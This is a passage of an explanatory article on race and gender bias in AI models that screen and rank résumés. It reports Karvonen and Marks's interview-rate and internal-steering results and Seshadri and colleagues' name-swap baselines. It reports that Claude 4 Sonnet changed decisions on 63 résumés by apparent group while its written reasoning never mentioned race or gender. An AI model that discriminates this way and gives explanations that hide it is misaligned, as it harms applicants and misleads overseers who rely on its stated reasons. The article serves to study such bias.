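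The effect depended on combinations of details. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason step by step before deciding. It came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although that test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, though they had seemed an obvious cause.

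Added context may expose an existing preference rather than create one. Suppose a Black name always raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.4. If the model would interview 98% of applicants anyway, the name raises the interview rate by less than one percentage point. If it would interview half of them, the same preference raises the rate by about ten points. A demanding company or a strict quota can move many applicants from near-certain acceptance to the borderline. Reporting the change in log-odds alongside the interview rates would help to show whether the context created the preference or exposed it.

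General sensitivity to edits is a poor explanation for these results, because it should not favour the same groups in every model. The names could still differ in something other than race, such as rarity or social class. Karvonen and Marks have two pieces of evidence against this explanation. The models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The researchers then found the pattern in each open model's internal state that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of texts. Holding this pattern at a neutral value reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, whether a name or a college signalled race. Rarity of names can't explain both results, but neither is conclusive alone, because a college also suggests prestige and region.

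The models' explanations revealed none of this. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent group, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### A baseline for name swaps

Karvonen and Marks did not measure how often decisions change when one White name replaces another. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) included this comparison in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, which tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. They swapped names both between and within groups, choosing names of similar frequency in a large collection of training text. In a further test, they kept the names and either added ten typing errors or removed the line breaks.

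Nearly half of the résumés in the top five dropped out after a name swap between groups, averaged over four models. Edits unrelated to race or gender sometimes pushed out about as many, so much of the movement came from general instability in the rankings rather than discrimination.

The rankings still favoured some groups over others. When the researchers pooled all versions of the résumés, White women were most often the largest group near the top of the rankings from Cohere's model (48% of the time, compared with 4% for Black men). White men were most often the largest group near the top of Mistral's (73%, compared with 5% for White women). The imbalance in Cohere's rankings was significant for only 6.9% of single job advertisements, but for 45% of occupations when the researchers combined the advertisements for each one. Combining them gave the test more data, which made a modest preference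 easier to detect.
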